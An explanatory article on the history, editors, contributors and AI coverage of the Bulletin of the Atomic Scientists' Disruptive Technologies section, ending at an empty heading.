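# The disruptive technologies section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and its editors

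## What is the disruptive technologies section, and what does it cover?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit publication about man-made threats to human survival. It sorts its articles by subject, and its "Disruptive Technologies" section covers artificial intelligence, cyber security, space, new weapons and, by some counts, biology.

The Bulletin began at the University of Chicago, where scientists had done much of the early work on the atomic bomb. In June 1945, before the first test, several of them signed the Franck Report, which warned the US government what the weapon would do to a city and proposed showing it to Japanese officials before any attack. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without such a demonstration. Kennette Benedict, the Bulletin's executive director from 2005 to 2015, described what happened next in the National Museum of Nuclear Science &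 History's *Kennette Benedict's Interview*. The university's president, Robert Hutchins, gave $10,000, a tenth of it his own money, for a conference on the bomb's consequences and a mimeographed newsletter, which became a magazine in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for the cover and set it at seven minutes to midnight because, she later said, "it just looked good."

That drawing became the Doomsday Clock, whose distance from midnight represents the danger of man-made global catastrophe. A panel of outside experts called the Science and Security Board chose the current setting, which the organisation announced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page says the panel's duties also include acting as the editorial advisory board and finding new experts to write.

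The website is free to read, and a premium magazine comes out every two months. By late 2025 the site had roughly 600,000 readers a month, about half of them outside the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *About us* page promises readers "achievable actions" along with its warnings, because the organisation is "not a debating society". It also promises to be nonpartisan, but admits to one prejudice: "We are opposed to extinction." The Bulletin's leaders have been open about its having a cause. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*, recorded in November 2016, Bronson, who succeeded Benedict, called it an advocate for science-based policy.

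### How the Bulletin came to cover more than the bomb

Most of what follows about the years after 2005 comes from *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025), a conversation between Benedict and John Mecklin, then the editor in chief. It is a friendly account by insiders, but parts of it can be checked against other documents.

Benedict arrived in October 2005 from the MacArthur Foundation, which had helped fund the Bulletin. The Bulletin was short of money. She also thought it had lost its focus and was "all over the map", with articles on human rights and regional conflicts. She wanted to bring it back to science and technology, which meant covering climate change and other technologies alongside nuclear weapons. Much general writing on world affairs had to make way, so the change also narrowed the Bulletin's remit, though people usually describe it as a widening.

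The public launch came on January 17, 2007, at a joint news conference in Washington and London. The board moved the Clock from seven to five minutes to midnight and for the first time gave climate change as a reason. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *5 minutes to midnight* (2007), it called the dangers of a warming climate "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. Benedict remembers the change as bringing in other technologies as well as climate change. The group had considered nanotechnology and bioterrorism before settling on climate, according to *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*, Brumfiel's (2007) news report for the journal Nature. The astronomer Martin Rees, one of the Bulletin's sponsors, warned in the press material, *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007), that "emerging technologies in the life sciences" could also end civilisation. But the board's own statement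 deals almost entirely with nuclear weapons and climate change and does not discuss biotechnology or AI.

Some board members objected that the expansion would dilute the Bulletin's mission, and by Benedict's account the Chicago Tribune made the same complaint about climate change. Board members were still arguing about it, a little less heatedly, when Mecklin joined in 2011. In a 2023 essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, Bronson still ranked the inclusion of climate change among the Bulletin's most controversial decisions.

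Benedict replies that the founders were interested in every kind of technology from the start, so she was only recovering something "in the DNA of the Bulletin". The magazine's history supports her claim. Eugene Rabinowitch, the founding editor, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the bomb to be only the first of many "dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science", and the magazine ran a cover story on global warming in 1978.

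This is a better defence of the magazine than of the Clock, though. A magazine can print separate articles on sea levels and warheads without either weakening the other. The Clock gives a single reading, which Rabinowitch had described as a measure of the danger in which people live "in the nuclear age", a passage the board quoted in its 2007 statement. Once climate change counts as well, that reading has to reflect both a process that takes decades and a war that could take minutes. Bronson grants the difference in time scale. She answers that the Clock addresses one question, whether humanity is at greater risk than it used to be, and that by the early twenty-first century nobody could answer it from nuclear weapons alone. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how much weight each danger should get, which is where a worry about dilution would apply.

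*Kennette Benedict* (2013), from the Center for Climate & Security, summarises an article in which Benedict had made a different case. She argued that humans created both threats, that people are complacent about both, and that governments can deal with either one only by cooperating. Her argument applies about as well to engineered viruses or AI as to climate change. Mecklin told Benedict in 2025 that her decisions had, in a way, led to the later coverage of such technologies.

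### From "biosecurity" to "disruptive technologies"

When Mecklin started in 2011, the Bulletin had three coverage areas: nuclear, climate and biosecurity (protection against dangerous germs, whether they spread naturally, by accident or on purpose). The biosecurity area "eventually morphed into disruptive technologies". Mecklin recalls seeing the new name as an opportunity, because few things could be more disruptive than advances in AI.

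Mecklin gives no date, and the short version omits that the Bulletin's usual phrase for some years in between was "emerging technologies". The phrase appears in a self-description that the Bulletin posted for an event around its seventieth year, and Bronson used it throughout the 2016 interview. The year-end roundup for 2017 was still about "emerging technological threats", judging by an extract that a user posted on the technology forum Slashdot (Lasrick, in *Neuro, Cyber, Slaughter*). In her preface to the Bulletin's *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (January 25, 2018), Bronson again named the three subjects as nuclear risk, climate change and emerging technologies.

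The phrase had changed five months later, when Spinazze (2018) told readers in *Great things happening on Monday!*, dated June 27, 2018, that a redesigned website would go live on July 2 and make it easier to find analysis on "nuclear risk, climate change, and disruptive technologies". The renaming therefore probably happened in the first half of 2018, most likely as part of the website redesign, though someone at the Bulletin may well have used "disruptive technologies" earlier.

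The Bulletin's AI coverage predates the new name. The editors announced "expanded coverage" of artificial intelligence, cyber security and automated warfare in the December 2016 roundup by Ivers (2016), when the old phrase was still in use.

### What the section covers

In 2016, Bronson offered a rough test for which technology stories belong in the Bulletin. It probably would not publish an article about driverless cars, however interesting, but would consider one about computers that rewrite their own code, perhaps without human involvement, to be a fit. The stakes must be existential, meaning they involve human extinction or permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. She added that the newer technologies did not yet rise to the level of nuclear weapons and climate change.

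The articles Ivers picked as the best of 2016 give an idea of the section's range. They predate the section's current name but cover most of its current subjects.

On AI, Edward Moore Geist argued that it was too late to ban "killer robots" because AI research had a long military history and an arms race was already under way. Geist wanted nations to start with informal measures. Researchers would build habits of security, and experts from different countries would hold unofficial talks (Track II diplomacy) to prepare for later arms-control agreements.

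Elaine Korzak's essay on cyber security reviewed the debate over rules for cyber warfare. Governments can take decades to agree on what they will and won't do with a new military technology, and in the meantime competing unwritten norms shape behaviour. That process had barely begun for cyber weapons.

Patricia Lewis and David Livingstone warned that satellites and their ground stations are vulnerable to hacking, and that attacks were already happening. Bryan Clark wrote about undersea military technology, including the threat that unmanned vehicles pose to the fibre-optic cables that carry financial and military traffic. Ivers also included an essay by Brad Allenby that traced the Western idea of humans merging with machines back to medieval Europe, so the section has covered intellectual history as well as policy.

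Some of these do not seem to pass Bronson's test. Cutting an undersea cable, for example, would not end the human race. Several are connected to catastrophe through nuclear weapons. The same unmanned craft that can reach a cable could upset nuclear deterrence at sea. Mecklin made such connections the theme of a magazine issue in late 2018. Its introduction listed cyberweapons, synthetic biology, artificial intelligence and advanced robotics among the "disruptive technologies" and raised, among other questions, whether AI and cyberweapons together might undermine the nuclear balance that had held since the Second World War. Much of what the section covers is dangerous indirectly, because it makes an older danger worse.

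The overlap between topics shows in how the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists labels its articles. An older listing has an article by Stephen Cimbala and Lawrence Korb under Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons, with no Disruptive Technologies label. In another listing, a piece by Mecklin has four labels: Artificial Intelligence, Biosecurity, Disruptive Technologies, and Technology and Security.

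### Where biology belongs

The section's least settled boundary is with biosecurity, the subject it grew from. Biosecurity has its own editor and, on the 2026 website, its own tab in the main menu, next to Disruptive Technologies and apparently equal to it. But the biosecurity page's web address places it inside the disruptive technologies directory, as a subdivision.

The Bulletin's own counts differ in the same way. The "About us" page names three main areas (nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies), so biology has to fit under the last. In December 2025 Mecklin counted four: nuclear weapons and energy, climate change, biological threats, and "other disruptive technologies", especially AI. The word "other" shows that Mecklin still classed biology as a disruptive technology, even while listing it separately.

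The Clock statements formally separate biological threats from disruptive technologies, and they cover AI under disruptive technologies except where it bears on biological threats. In the biological section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board refers readers to a separate "disruptive technology sidebar" for the general advance of generative AI. The Bulletin's 2026 statement also has a section on biological threats, where the board discusses AI tools that could help someone design a pathogen.

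An article from September 4, 2026 shows how the editors apply this from day to day. In the opinion piece *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) starts from a recent demonstration that AI can be used to produce novel viruses, and calls for layers of defence before anyone can turn that ability into a weapon. Although the piece could also fit the disruptive technologies section, its only subject heading is Biosecurity, and Matt Field, the biosecurity editor, handled it. AI appears as a tag, alongside "bioweapons".

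The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used to apply its labels more loosely. An undated Bulletin listing of the section's articles includes a piece on biology labeled both Biosecurity and Disruptive Technologies, and a column by Laura Kahn labeled only Biosecurity. The website evidently treated biosecurity as a branch of the section at that time. If it still does, readers who browse the section may find Guerra's article even though it lacks the section's label.

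Neither the Disruptive Technologies label nor the section's web directory gives an accurate count of the Bulletin's AI articles. Counting only labeled articles would leave out Guerra's piece on AI and viruses and Cimbala and Korb's on AI and nuclear weapons. Counting everything in the directory would include biosecurity articles that have nothing to do with AI. The AI tag is probably a better guide, if the editors apply it consistently.

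## Who has edited and written the section's AI coverage?

Outside experts write most of the section, and a handful of staff editors choose and edit their work. Sara Goudarzi, a science journalist and novelist, has been the disruptive technologies editor since at least late 2025. She doesn't handle everything the Bulletin publishes on AI, because the editors divide articles among themselves by the danger each one covers, and AI comes up in most of those dangers.

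### How the editors divide the work

The editor in chief, who was John Mecklin until the summer of 2026, runs the editorial side. The Science and Security Board has had an advisory role since 2008, when, Benedict told Mecklin, she restructured the Bulletin's board and made a separate body responsible for money and communications.

Each subject has its own editor under the editor in chief, though the Bulletin has often given that person the title "associate editor." Ahmed (2021), in *McKenzie joins the Bulletin as associate editor*, reported that Jessica McKenzie had joined under that title to oversee climate coverage. A post on Goudarzi's Bluesky feed from about November 2025 lists the editors to pitch on other subjects: Goudarzi for disruptive technologies, Matt Field for biosecurity and health, and François Diaz-Maurin for nuclear energy and weapons.

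This explains some of the odd labeling of AI articles. In October 2026 the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin published the essay *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. It argues that existing systems are dangerous enough because, in a crisis, AI could amplify the blind spots in human judgement, speed up escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb. Diaz-Maurin edited the essay, and the Bulletin filed it under Nuclear Weapons without an AI label.

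Diaz-Maurin also writes about AI. In *AI for peace*, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported from a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican. The participants warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions on which survival depends, and they urged governments to halt both arms races and the public to mobilise. The article has the Disruptive Technologies label as well as labels for AI and nuclear weapons, so an article's label doesn't reliably show which editor was in charge of it.

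### Why outsiders write so much of it

Outside authors wrote nine of the ten articles labeled Disruptive Technologies in two old listings from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They wrote all five in a listing that was online in April 2024 and four of the five in an undated one, where Field wrote the fifth. Ten articles is a small sample, and not all of them are about AI, but the pattern fits what the Bulletin's leaders have said about how they work.

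Part of the reason is that the Bulletin used to have almost no staff. During the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the editor, Mindy Kay Bricker, had perhaps one or two part-time colleagues. Benedict and the office coordinator wrote stories and recruited nearly half of the board to write too. Mecklin, who arrived that year, remembers "everybody doing about 12 jobs at once".

The staff has grown since, but the Bulletin kept the habit because it suits the magazine's purpose. Benedict thought scientists were frustrated that few people paid attention to their deep knowledge. She saw the Bulletin's main mission as having editors help them turn that knowledge into articles a broad audience could follow. Mecklin found that almost any major scientist would answer an email, and that experts often offered ideas of their own.

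The magazine articles that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) promoted in its New Year newsletter include examples of this AI coverage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an expert on AI governance, argued that powerful companies and geopolitical rivalry are driving the technology, and that the Bulletin is well placed to supply independent voices on its science and risks. Jacob N. Shapiro and Vestal McIntyre wrote about what happens when people can no longer believe what they see. They argued that a society that can't agree on basic facts about its own history has no basis for holding politicians responsible. Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram expect AI and powerful engineering techniques to require broader and more adaptive biosecurity defences.

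Some of the outside contributors have other ties to the Bulletin. Shapiro had also written for the section by April 2024, with a different co-author. The Bulletin welcomed Lin to its Science and Security Board, which advises the editors, in an announcement on its *What's new at the Bulletin* page, online by August 2026. The Bulletin has long published articles by its advisers, as the Fukushima issue shows. An article by a board member is less independent of the Bulletin than one by a stranger, though this doesn't weaken Lin's argument.

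The authors don't have to agree with one another or with the staff. Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review in CJR's *Q&A* (2023) that staff and contributors had always offered a variety of views on each subject, "some conflicting". So no single essay should be read as the Bulletin's position on AI.

### Sara Goudarzi

Goudarzi came to the subject through general science writing. According to the Bulletin's *Sara Goudarzi* page, her work has appeared in Scientific American, The New York Times and National Geographic News. She has also published a novel, *The Almond in the Apricot*, and several children's books, including *Leila's Day at the Pool*.

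Goudarzi was writing for the Bulletin by the end of May 2023, when she covered the statement in which AI researchers and executives warned of a risk of extinction. For the section, she also interviewed the physicist Sid Redner about why ideas go viral, and shared the interview in November 2025. Each year she selects the section's best articles, and her 2025 selection concentrated on the growing influence of large technology companies.

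Goudarzi's job is clearer than her title, which varies between sources. In December 2024, the *Staff directory* of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed a biosecurity editor and two associate editors but no disruptive technologies editor. By November 2025, Goudarzi was calling herself "Disruptive tech editor" on Bluesky, and the Bulletin called her "disruptive technologies editor" in its newsletter of January 1, 2026. However, her biography on the Bulletin's site still called her an associate editor in September 2026.

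She may have gained the new title during 2025 without anyone updating the biography. Or "associate editor" may still be her formal rank, and "disruptive technologies editor" may describe her work, as "overseeing climate change coverage" described McKenzie's. The second explanation seems a little more likely, given how the Bulletin has used the rank before. There is no sign that she stopped covering the subject in 2026.

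### Susan D'Agostino's interviews

Susan D'Agostino wrote the section's interview with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers to warn of catastrophe. She has a doctorate in mathematics from Dartmouth College and wrote and illustrated *How To Free Your Inner Mathematician*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Susan D'Agostino joins the Bulletin* (2021) announced her appointment as associate editor on February 22, 2021. She was first assigned to nuclear risk, according to the organisation's *Bulletin's Susan D'Agostino earns MA in science writing* (2021), published that September. She had just finished the degree at Johns Hopkins University and said it had sharpened her skills for reporting on complex topics.

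The Bengio interview came out in October 2023. Bengio founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He had testified on AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee that July. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) said in its October 19 newsletter that the interview covered alarming headlines about AI, taboos among researchers, and why leading experts disagree about the danger.

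Bengio worried mainly about how fast AI was developing. According to *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*, a report on the AI news site The Decoder, he told D'Agostino that AI could develop faster than governments can learn to regulate it, with consequences for democracy and national security. The interview took its headline from his proposal for an organisation to defend humanity.

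He said regulation could make a catastrophe less likely, "push back the time when something really bad is going to happen", or limit the damage, but he did not claim it would remove the danger. He treated the first two effects as equivalent. That makes sense if the chance of disaster is roughly constant each year, since lowering the yearly chance also lengthens the expected wait. But if the danger comes all at once with a particular advance in AI, a delay helps only if people use the extra time to prepare.

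Bengio also warned that if a few companies hold most of the AI capability, they could dominate the economy and perhaps gain political control, even if AI never escapes human control. Two years later, the Bulletin made much the same concern the theme of The AI Power Trip.

D'Agostino seems to have left the staff by the time the interview appeared, because the newsletter called her a "science writer", not an editor. The Bulletin filed another of her interviews under climate change and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

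Long interviews suit the Bulletin because they bring in experts who might never find time to write an essay, and they let the interviewer press for explanations. They also give one person a lot of space, so a reader who first learned about AI risk from the Bengio interview would have heard mainly from someone already convinced that the danger is serious.

### Other staff writers, fellows and freelancers

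Matt Field used to write for the section himself, as his byline in the undated listing shows. He now focuses mostly on biosecurity. His selection of the best coverage of 2025 was largely about US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s changes to public health and research. He deals with AI mainly when it could help someone make a pathogen, as in the Guerra article he edited. The Bulletin has also filed at least one article by Dawn Stover under AI. Her other subjects include nuclear energy and biosecurity.

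The Bulletin appoints editorial fellows to write on one subject area for a fixed term, so it can have a regular writer on a topic without hiring another editor. The December 2024 directory listed four. At the start of 2026, the Bulletin promoted magazine articles about AI and algorithms by Abi Olvera, then a fellow, and Trenton W. Ford, a former fellow.

Ford wrote about how algorithms sort people into categories and how that deepens social division. "The challenge isn't merely cultural or political: It's structural," Ford argued, attributing it to the algorithms, the metrics and the questions people ask.

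Olvera argued that the choices governments and research funders are making now about how to govern AI and what to study could set defaults that last for generations. Olvera therefore wanted researchers from many fields to work together soon on better frameworks for those choices. The argument assumes only that early policies are hard to reverse, and doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. That assumption is plausible for laws and institutions but less obviously true of research priorities, which funders can change fairly quickly.

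Freelance reporters gather other people's views, whereas Ford and Olvera were arguing for their own. For an article on how a new US visa fee would affect AI research, for instance, Jeremy Hsu asked economists and immigration experts for their views. The article appeared in the newsletter in which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) announced The AI Power Trip.

### From Mecklin to Weinberger

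Mecklin oversaw this part of the coverage as deputy editor before running the whole publication. The role included biological and chemical weapons and "emerging threats in a variety of fields", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin* (2013). The announcement mentioned the life sciences but not AI, though Mecklin was already interested in AI. Earlier, Mecklin was an investigative reporter at the Houston Post and then the top editor of two magazines, High Country News and Miller-McCune.

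Mecklin joined the Bulletin in 2011 and became editor in chief on January 1, 2014, after the Bulletin announced the appointment on December 10, 2013. Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), an interview from June, described Mecklin as retiring "after 15 years", counting from 2011. In a post the month before, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted 12 years in the job, starting from 2014. According to the 2013 announcement, Bricker became editor in 2010, but Mecklin gives the year as 2011.

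In the June interview, Mecklin described the disruptive technologies as a "grab bag." He said that the United States and China were "very stupidly" in an AI arms race that they could have avoided, and that smarter leaders would negotiate a way out of it. He also complained that the technology industry was spending its vast resources on fending off regulation. Mecklin said that the Bulletin published people who disagreed with him, but the editor in chief helps choose which articles to commission, so a change of editor could affect the AI coverage.

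In August 2026, the Bulletin announced Sharon Weinberger as its new editor in chief. Weinberger has written about national security for more than 25 years and was the Wall Street Journal's national security editor from 2022 to 2026, according to Hachette's author biography, *Sharon Weinberger*. Her books include *The Imagineers of War*, a history of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that funded much of the early work on AI. *A Nuclear Family Vacation* describes travels through the world of atomic weapons, and *Imaginary Weapons* is about what she called the Pentagon's "scientific underworld". She has held fellowships at Harvard, MIT and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Judging from her past work, she might give more space to military uses of AI, but this is only a guess.

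In *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*, published on August 5, Mecklin (2026) invited applications for fellowships in biosecurity and "disruptive technology/AI". The editor in chief chooses the fellows after consulting the chief executive, Alexandra Bell, and the editorial staff. The Bulletin planned to announce the names in September, so Weinberger, not Mecklin, probably made this early decision about AI coverage.

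## How did AI come to take up so much of the section?

AI was one of several subjects in the section until the end of 2022, and it became the main one in 2023. OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, probably helped cause this change. But the editors had already been publishing articles on AI for years, and Mecklin had been interested in it for even longer.

### Mecklin's early interest

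Mecklin told Benedict that the interest in AI dated from about 2006. Mecklin had lived near the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Pensacola, Florida, a small centre for advanced AI projects then led by Kenneth Ford, a computer scientist who had worked at NASA. Mecklin knew someone there, went to his evening presentations, and concluded that AI was "going to be a major deal". Benedict remembers AI as one of the first things Mecklin talked about after joining the Bulletin in 2011.

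Mecklin also names Martin Rees as someone who saw early that AI might be an existential risk. Rees was involved with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

In Mecklin's view, the Bulletin's early AI stories, some of them on ethics, made it a place for people who worried about AI as an existential danger, and especially about a superintelligence "that would turn us all into pets or kill us all". This is plausible for a magazine that depends on outside authors. Experts are more likely to offer articles to a publication that takes their subject seriously, so a few early pieces can bring in many later ones. But his account is an editor's recollection of being right early, and it doesn't show how much AI coverage there was.

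### Before ChatGPT

Some old article lists from the Bulletin's website give a rough idea. They show authors and subject labels but no dates, and appear to predate ChatGPT.

One such list from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has twelve articles. Five are labeled AI, five biosecurity and four cyber security, with two labeled both AI and cyber security. AI therefore had about as much space as biology. A slightly earlier copy of the list has eleven of the same articles and an AI count of four, so a single new article was enough to change the result.

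Other lists differ much more. In one from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, five of the ten articles have the AI label, while in another only one of eleven does. The five appear in a row, starting with one by Mecklin, and are probably the introduction and articles from a single magazine issue. Leaving out the duplicate copy, the lists have 33 articles, 11 of them with the AI label. AI is a more common label than biosecurity or cyber security, but nearly half of the AI articles are those five.

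AI also tended to appear alongside another subject. In a Bulletin list of twelve articles labeled AI, eight also have a label for cyber security, nuclear matters, climate change or synthetic biology. Pavel Sharikov and Kenshin Cho each wrote one that the editors filed under AI, cyber security and nuclear weapons.

The editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists changed how they label articles, so repeating the label count on a recent list would make the Bulletin appear to be losing interest in AI. Its *artificial intelligence* page collects articles with that tag. Of the twelve from around late 2024 and early 2025, only three have the AI label. Even Johnathan Falcone's memo to Donald Trump about AI in nuclear command and control has only the Disruptive Technologies label, where earlier editors might have added two or three more.

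The tags are little better. In 2026 the editors tagged Guerra's article on engineered viruses "AI", the essay by Slovic and Lin "AI-nuclear risk", and the Vatican report by Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin "AI arms race" and "AI ethics". None of them has the tag "artificial intelligence". On the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *large language models* page, which covers the technology behind chatbots, Goudarzi's own "Popping the chatbot hype balloon" appears under Special Topics, without the AI label or the section's label. A list of articles about one subject also can't show what share of the section that subject takes up.

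### Goudarzi's year-end reviews

Goudarzi's annual reviews are better evidence of when the coverage changed, because the same editor chose the articles each time. In the review dated December 29, 2022, Goudarzi (2022) picked four articles to represent the year's main events and concerns. Only one, a three-part package on the ethics, economics and artistic consequences of machine-made art, was mainly about AI.

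The other three were about older worries. Alan C. Miller, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist, assessed how susceptible the public is to misinformation. Another covered the digital surveillance that US states might use against women seeking abortions, which Goudarzi noted could involve AI. The last was about Russia and China's joint propaganda on the war in Ukraine, and whether it changes people's opinions or just reinforces their biases. Goudarzi didn't mention ChatGPT, which had come out a month earlier.

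A year later, a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) introduced her review of 2023 by saying that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in the Bulletin's digital pages. Authors and editors had been trying to explain how the new applications work and their risks and possibilities. In the September issue of the print-style magazine, Mecklin's *Introduction* (2023) also discussed AI's "hype, peril, and promise". But when the newsletter promoted the six best magazine articles of the year, the three subjects it mentioned were "Broken Arrows" (accidents with nuclear weapons), the Museum of Failure and a group of emergency responders.

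In late 2024, much of the AI coverage was about elections and the incoming Trump administration. Ali Nouri wrote about AI being "on the ballot", and Thomas Gaulkin interviewed a volunteer who had used AI in Pakistan's election campaign. Petra Molnar covered Trump's plans for border technology. In another of the memos to Trump, Walter Scheirer asked for policies that addressed real concerns about AI instead of speculative ones.

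Her 2025 selection was about the influence of large technology companies, with a headline about how they had "redefined governance and the economy". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) added that the articles explored "the AI revolution".

The reviews are short selections by one person, so they show what Goudarzi thought important, not how many articles the section ran. They do suggest that AI coverage grew partly because AI became part of some subjects the section was already covering in 2022. That year, for example, the story on Russian propaganda was about social media influencers and spam services, while a later article by Annie Newport and Nina Jankowicz was about Russian networks flooding the internet with propaganda to corrupt AI chatbots. An editor could count the later article as one on propaganda or on AI. Part of AI's apparent growth therefore reflects changes in propaganda,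 elections and borders, which the section would have covered anyway.

Mecklin (2018) listed AI as just one of several disruptive technologies. By December 2025, Goudarzi was describing the field largely in terms of AI. Goudarzi (2025) wrote in *Introduction* that misinformation and AI were two connected forces shaping society, and that AI had made new kinds of misinformation easier to spread at scale.

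### AI in the rest of the Bulletin

Goudarzi's introduction appeared in the Bulletin's eightieth-anniversary issue, which had separate groups of articles on nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity and disruptive technology. Her disruptive technology group had four articles (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Two were about AI in general, one was partly about realistic fake images and documents, and one was about the algorithms that sort people on social media. None was mainly about space, robots or cyber security.

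AI came up in two of the other groups. According to a newsletter summary (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), Héloïse Fayet argued in her article on managing nuclear risk in an AI world that leaders now have far more information than in earlier nuclear eras, but also more noise and deception, which could cause them to misread a crisis. The biosecurity group included the piece by Batalis and Venkatram on AI and biological engineering. In all, six of the issue's twelve main articles dealt at least partly with AI or algorithms, though neither of the two on climate change seems to have.

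This continued in 2026. In January, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) led a newsletter with an article about tracking the harm AI does. In February, it was a partner in Outrider's *Decision Time* (2026), an event on AI and the US nuclear arsenal. The Vatican report followed in July, Guerra's article in September, and Slovic and Lin's essay in October. AI had become a subject for the whole publication, and editors responsible for other subjects handled all three of these pieces.

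AI had not taken over the whole publication, though. The July 2026 magazine issue was about films, and *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) presented essays on the best and perhaps some of the worst films about nuclear risk, climate change, biological threats and AI, in that order. The November issue opened with an introduction on the Trump administration and the future of climate science (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Of the 22 archive pieces the editors chose for the eightieth anniversary, only one was evidently about AI, Dawn Stover's "Will AI make us crazy?" from 2023. An archive going back to 1945 will naturally favour nuclear weapons, but none of the five pieces chosen from the 2010s, when Mecklin was already interested in AI, was about it either.

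AI appears to have dominated the section since about 2023, judging by the editor's own selections and descriptions. This is not true of the Bulletin as a whole, or of the section before ChatGPT.

### Why the coverage grew

Mecklin's interest explains why the Bulletin had editors and authors ready when AI became a major public issue, but not why AI coverage grew when it did. The editors had promised in 2016 to expand that coverage, and Mecklin had been editor in chief for almost nine years when Goudarzi put together her varied selection for 2022. Something else must have changed in 2023.

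AI probably came to take up so much of the section because of events in the field. ChatGPT brought the technology to public attention, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. One article on the *large language models* page describes what happened when weapons experts tried to make GPT-4 "do bad things". The Bulletin's Science and Security Board reacted as the editors did, and in its January 2024 Clock statement it called the advance of generative AI the most significant development in disruptive technology of the previous year. It noted that the advance had led some respected experts to worry about existential risk, while others thought such worries were speculative and distracted from immediate harms. Disputes like this also lead to more articles, because each side has arguments to answer.

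There was also more to report on. The newsletter on AI harms drew on the AI Incident Database, in which researchers have been documenting harmful outcomes of AI since 2018. By December 2024 it had 861 entries, half of them added since 2022. Some of the increase may come from people looking harder for incidents once AI was in the news, so it probably overstates how much the harm grew. This matters less for explaining press coverage, because few journalists write about incidents that nobody records.

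The partial separation of biosecurity from the section could have raised AI's share without anyone writing more about AI. Of the twelve articles on the old list, five are about AI and five are about biosecurity. Without the biosecurity articles, AI's share rises from 42 percent to 71 percent (five of seven). That is enough to make any comparison between old and new lists suspect. But the separation can't explain the change in Goudarzi's reviews, because none of her four picks for 2022 was about biology, and three were still mainly about something other than AI.

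In October 2025, the Bulletin announced a year-long project on AI and power, supported by the Future of Life Institute (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI Power Trip*, 2025). AI had already been prominent in the section for more than two years, so the grant could not have started the growth in coverage. It may well have kept the volume high, since Mecklin said that it was paying for major investigative reporting, which a small newsroom could not easily afford otherwise.

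It is hard to tell how much of the later coverage was due to the money and how much to events. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman 2026), published in June, discusses whether governments can use export controls on Anthropic's AI models, given that such controls have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods. Goudarzi edited the article, and the Bulletin filed it under The AI Power Trip. A government directive about the models was in the news, so she would probably have wanted an article on it even without the money.

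## What does the section say about AI risk, and who pays for it?

Some of the Bulletin's authors fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, while others think such fears draw attention away from harms that are already happening. The most consistent theme is suspicion of the companies that build AI. That suspicion is also the subject of The AI Power Trip, a reporting project. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $315,975 for the project.

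### AI as an existential risk

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's "Stopping the Clock on catastrophic AI risk" appeared with the disruptive technology articles in the December 2025 anniversary issue. According to the Bulletin's summary, he argues that AI is already capable enough to create new global risks and make old ones worse, which is one reason he wants independent experts to scrutinise the technology.

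In her introduction, Goudarzi quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that experts are "nowhere near a consensus view on what the next decade of AI holds". Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a "radical uncertainty" and urged everyone to stay alert to both AI and how experts and institutions react to it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument from uncertainty needs a further premise, that missing a real catastrophe would do far more harm than responding to a false alarm. Without it, a sceptic could reply that uncertainty favours neither side, and that a government might just as well give its limited attention to harms it can measure. The premise is hard to deny where extinction is possible, but it justifies modest precautions more easily than drastic ones. The argument therefore supports the independent scrutiny Ó hÉigeartaigh asks for, but it would need more to support a halt to AI development.

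The Bulletin's leaders have described the danger of AI in different ways. In May 2023 its chief executive, then Rachel Bronson, co-wrote a Newsweek article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". A year later she was more cautious. The podcaster Liron Shapira has quoted her as saying "we're not yet convinced that it's existential." The Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report* includes AI among the "human-caused existential threats" it covers. That could be a change of mind, but the phrase is from a mission statement, which has to cover everything the organisation publishes, and Newsweek's editors may have written the 2023 headline.

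Shapira thinks the Bulletin worries too little about rogue AI. In an interview with Daniel Holz, who chairs the Science and Security Board, Shapira asked why the people who set the Clock don't treat it as the most urgent danger.

### Present harms first

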